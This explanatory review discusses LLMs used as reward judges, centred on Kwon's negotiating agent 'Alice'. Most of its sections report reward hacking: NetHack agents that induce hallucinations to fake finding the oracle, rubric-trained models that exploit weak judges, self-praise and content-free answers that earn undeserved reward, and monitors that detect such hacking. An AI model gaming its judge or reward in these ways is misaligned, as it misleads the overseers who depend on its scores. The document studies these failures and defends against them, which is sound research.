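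Broader surveys of values suggest that models vary less than people do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 LLMs and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found that ten leading models were nearly uniform where people varied widely, but the models ranked values in much the same order as its 47 human participants did on average. The two studies differ on how close models are to a typical person, but both give a user with unusual values more reason to spell them out.

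These surveys asked models about values but did not test the models as judges. They have little bearing on a prompt that explains a $3 cut-off, because the user has already specified the standard. They matter more when the prompt gives only a single word like "fair" or "considerate".

The LLM may also give no sign that the word was vague. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming problems with important details missing. On 50 to 73 percent of the problems, depending on the model and problem set, all ten programs a model wrote behaved the same way. Writing code is a different task from judging, but the result suggests that a user can't rely on repeated verdicts to disagree when a description is unclear.

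### Stronger models, better explanations, more questions

Text-davinci-002 is an old model, and a newer one might judge better what the user meant. Kwon's own tests partly support this, since the much smaller GPT-2 labelled negotiations about 15 points less accurately than GPT-3. Better models should also make fewer factual mistakes, such as getting the definition of Rawlsian fairness wrong.

Bias has not fallen as steadily. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts in 100 changed beyond what chance would explain. The average across the tests was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and 9.7 for the median of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but even one of the strongest it tested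 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when two answers were swapped. Using a panel of judges also helps less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models amount to about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Users could also write better explanations, since explanations affected accuracy more than anything else in the prompt in Kwon's results. But a user who can explain exactly what counts as stubborn could almost write the rule. Explanations are most useful for a word like "polite", where examples and reasons are easier to give than a rule.

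Kwon's dissertation proposes asking people for more information when their objectives are "poorly defined or biased", with an algorithm that keeps the number of questions low. Kwon's earlier paper *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) shows how such questions can work in the negotiation task. The system scores each negotiation by Alice's least expected move and sends only the most unusual ones to an expert, who supplies a suitable response for Bob. This saves effort, but the expert's responses teach Bob how to negotiate without clarifying what a user means by "versatile".

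Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, come closer to that. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and is careful about the laptop but not about the distance to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and treats the importance of distance as unknown. It then shows the user two routes that differ in distance, says what it is unsure about, and asks which is better. In simulation, starting from an estimate that included this uncertainty beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the estimate and the explanation each helped the robot infer the person's preferences. However, the method needs a list of features that might matter, and nobody has such a list for politeness.

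An LLM could write the questions itself, but Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) note in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* that LLMs mostly answer a request as it stands. When the researchers prompted four models to ask about the user's real objective in five standard planning problems, the models became much better at identifying it in some of the problems.

Kwon's dissertation also includes an algorithm that gathers information without human help. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), a tidying robot asks itself follow-up questions and looks for the answers with its camera. It leaves a toy sports car alone because the LLM infers that the car is on display. But an algorithm can't use a camera to find out how stubborn the user wants Alice to be.

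Asking users questions can fill in what they left out, but it doesn't correct the LLM's errors in judging negotiations. A user could answer every question about what "polite" means, and the LLM could still accept too many rude negotiations as polite.

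## Can a trained policy exploit the language model's verdicts?

Wrong verdicts do more damage if training steers the agent towards them. Kwon and colleagues tested both the labels and the agents they trained. The table shows average policy accuracy, with the same baselines as for labelling accuracy.

| Task | Trained on LLM's reward | Trained on baseline's reward | Trained on ground-truth reward |
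|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the negotiation task, training on the LLM's verdicts worked almost as well as training on the exact rule. But the agents in all three tasks had little room to exploit a flaw in the verdicts. In the two simpler tasks, they had only two or four options, and the LLM had already judged every situation they could produce. Alice, the negotiating agent, had more freedom, but she had only five kinds of move and trained on 250 sets of items and values.

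Labelling accuracy was also a poor guide to the trained agents' performance. In the matrix games, the LLM's labelling accuracy was 0.61, but the agents' accuracy was 0.88. When a game has two correct outcomes and the LLM identifies only one, the agent can still learn that one. Agents trained for total welfare and equality always chose a correct outcome, and those trained for the other two concepts did so 75 percent of the time.

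A trained agent can also do worse than the accuracy of its labels suggests. The small network's mostly negative labels for "versatile" were about as accurate as the LLM's, but Alice rarely earned a reward from them and did not learn the style. Agents trained on GPT-2's labels were 49 points less accurate than those trained on GPT-3's, although the labels themselves differed by only 15 points.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that reward hacking, or chance, may explain why an agent trained on the exact rule can do worse than one trained on the LLM's verdicts. But in their example, the "competitive" agent reached fewer deals, which looks more like the result of a risky strategy that often failed. Alice earns nothing under the exact rule when there is no deal, because she hasn't beaten Bob.

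### Misread descriptions and incomplete ones

An LLM judge can reward bad behaviour because it misapplies the user's description, for example by labelling Alice stubborn when she has changed her offer. It can also reward bad behaviour while applying the description correctly, if the description leaves out something the user cares about. A more accurate judge helps only with the first problem.

One of Kwon and colleagues' sample negotiations shows the second. There is one hat, worth 7 points to each player. The agent trained to be stubborn keeps asking for the hat and a ball, Bob keeps asking for the hat, and they end with 0 points each. The verdict "stubborn" is correct, but a user who wants a stubborn salary negotiator presumably also wants to reach a deal. This agent reached one in 82 percent of its negotiations, compared with 98 percent for the versatile agent. But it averaged 1.36 points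 more than Bob, so some users would accept the higher risk of no deal, and the prompt doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

An LLM's reward can also cause trouble when combined with another reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a computer game about exploring a monster-filled dungeon. The LLM Llama 2 compared pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and picked the better one. A reward model trained on these choices then scored the messages an agent met while playing. A message's score shrank each time it reappeared, so an agent gained little from triggering the same one repeatedly.

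In the hardest task, the game environment also gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30 percent of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like other characters. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking until it looked like the oracle, and the software marked the task as complete.

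The agent was gaming the environment's own reward, not the LLM's. The environment's reward did not depend on whether the oracle was real. But agents trained only on that reward did not find this trick, which requires surviving for thousands of turns, and the agent had learned to survive from the LLM's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour when used alone.

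A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to find the real oracle. A user could hardly have predicted that the wording would matter so much. But this was one task in one game, and the loophole was easy to close. Agents still did well when success during hallucinations no longer counted, though their success rate was somewhat lower.

### Policies that can write anything

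The best evidence on exploitation comes from training language models with rubrics, where the policy can produce any text it likes. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. With a single criterion, such as "Alice is stubborn", this has the same structure as Kwon's yes-or-no reward. One difference is that each question usually has its own rubric, written by experts or another LLM.

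In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a standard way to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to separate test questions. In the medical runs, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and started to fall, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. In the science runs, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If the weaker judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have kept moving together.

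Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated judges' mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the policy's newly passed criteria that all three checkers rejected.

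| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the checkers on 83 percent of the medical criteria. That figure covers all criteria, while the table covers only new passes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, it would have been hard to predict from 83 percent agreement that most new passes would eventually be wrong. The judge made ordinary mistakes, passing answers that met half of a two-part criterion, inferring claims that the answer never made, or accepting answers that only addressed the right general topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

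The gaps in the rubric remained even with the stronger judge. On the medical questions, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

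The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9 percent depended on correctness or on leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Kwon's description of "stubborn" has a similar gap, because it covers what Alice should do but not what she should avoid.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their evidence about the rubrics' weights is correlational. Their checkers are also LLMs with their own biases. But a bias towards long answers would have favoured the trained model, so it can't explain why the checkers preferred the original.

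### Which flaws training finds

Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open which flaws training will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting flaws in a judge. They added 0.5 to the score of any answer that had a certain feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health.

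Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. It did not appear for blessings in the instruction tasks or for the format in the health tasks, possibly because the model so rarely produced them there. Hacking tended to begin earlier when the feature had often occurred in good answers at the start of training, since training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones, and hacking through self-praise began last in both sets of tasks.

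Policies usually exploited a flaw quickly once they had found it. The exception was the format bonus, which required a format the model could produce only 66 percent of the time even when told to. The damage could be large. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, ordinary training raised the score to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. These results come mainly from one 4-billion-parameter model, with a single planted flaw at a time. Real judges have many overlapping biases, and nobody knows in advance how large they are.

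Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used flaws that judges already had. Their judges compared a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one, and some accepted content-free text that neither solved the problem nor gave an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of such text. They predicted that a policy would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure,

exposure = N · p · FPR,

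where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers in which the untrained policy produces this kind of text, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of bad answers that earn a reward in each step.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and the judge accepts one kind of content-free text 63 percent of the time. If 4 percent of the policy's answers are this kind of text, about 6.5 bad answers earn a reward in each step. If 0.3 percent are, only about 0.5 do. In the main experiments, no policy exploited any kind of text with an exposure below 1.92. Only the first case is above that level, though the judge's flaw is the same in both.

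Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the right flaw in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's production rate alone in 2. A judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three.

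Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets a learning signal of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The signal was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, where vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems, where they accepted more than 60 percent. An undeserved reward therefore changes the policy most when there are few legitimate ways to earn a reward. Kwon and colleagues used other algorithms, so the size of the effect may differ for Alice.

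Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the policy later switched to another kind of text that the judge accepted even more often. The study also used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which produced content-free text by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues had to train it to do so before the experiment, so their results don't show how often this would happen naturally. The threshold of 1.92 is also specific to their setup. But exposure matters in Kwon's method too. If the LLM wrongly approves a way of negotiating that Alice already uses a tenth of the time, she will learn to exploit it much sooner than one she almost never tries.

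### Defences

A robust enough judge can remove a known flaw. Lyu and colleagues trained policies in six runs against xVerify, a small model built to check answers, and none exploited it. xVerify accepted each kind of content-free text on at most 0.4 percent of the problems. Newer models are not necessarily this robust. Of two general-purpose judges from 2026 in the same model family, one accepted one kind of content-free text 85 percent of the time, while the other accepted no kind more than 1.5 percent of the time. All of these judges had a correct answer to compare with, which does not exist when a judge must decide whether something is "polite".

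Stronger judges cost more. The one that Yang, Guo and colleagues used for checking cost 20 times as much per word as their training judge, so they used it only occasionally. Their cheaper defence is to ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always counts toward the reward. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points, but the score still declined. In the science runs, it fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. The method also needs a rubric with many criteria, whereas Kwon's prompt has one.

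Ordinary code can do part of the judging. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an LLM only extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with a reference that the LLM never sees. On answers written to fool the system, the false-positive rate was 18.0 percent, compared with 21.2 percent without the program and 22.4 percent when the LLM could see the reference. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95 percent in all three cases, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the difference. The misleading answers were specially constructed, and a rate of 18 percent still leaves many false positives for a policy to find. A program could likewise score the countable parts of Kwon's negotiation task and leave judgements such as politeness to the LLM.

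*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses incomplete descriptions by having one LLM attack the rubric before training. This LLM writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric. In the paper's example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The same procedure could have produced an example of the standoff over the hat before Alice was trained, and the user could then have added that she should reach a deal. The procedure can't find omissions that the first LLM doesn't exploit or that the second doesn't judge to be serious.

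Developers can also audit the policy and the judge together. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in nine. However, fixing the top flaw isn't enough. In two of these runs, they blocked the kind of text that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. An audit also covers only the flaws that somebody has listed. In Kwon's two simpler tasks, a person could check every stored verdict. For the negotiations, it would make sense to start with whatever Alice does most often before training.

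Some exploitation will probably get past these checks, so it helps to monitor the training itself. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that reads training logs and looks for changes in the policy's answers. The best version detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. With a small agent like Alice, a person can also read some of the negotiations after training, as the ten participants in Kwon's pilot study did. Anyone who read the standoff over the hat would notice the problem, even though the LLM's verdict was correct.
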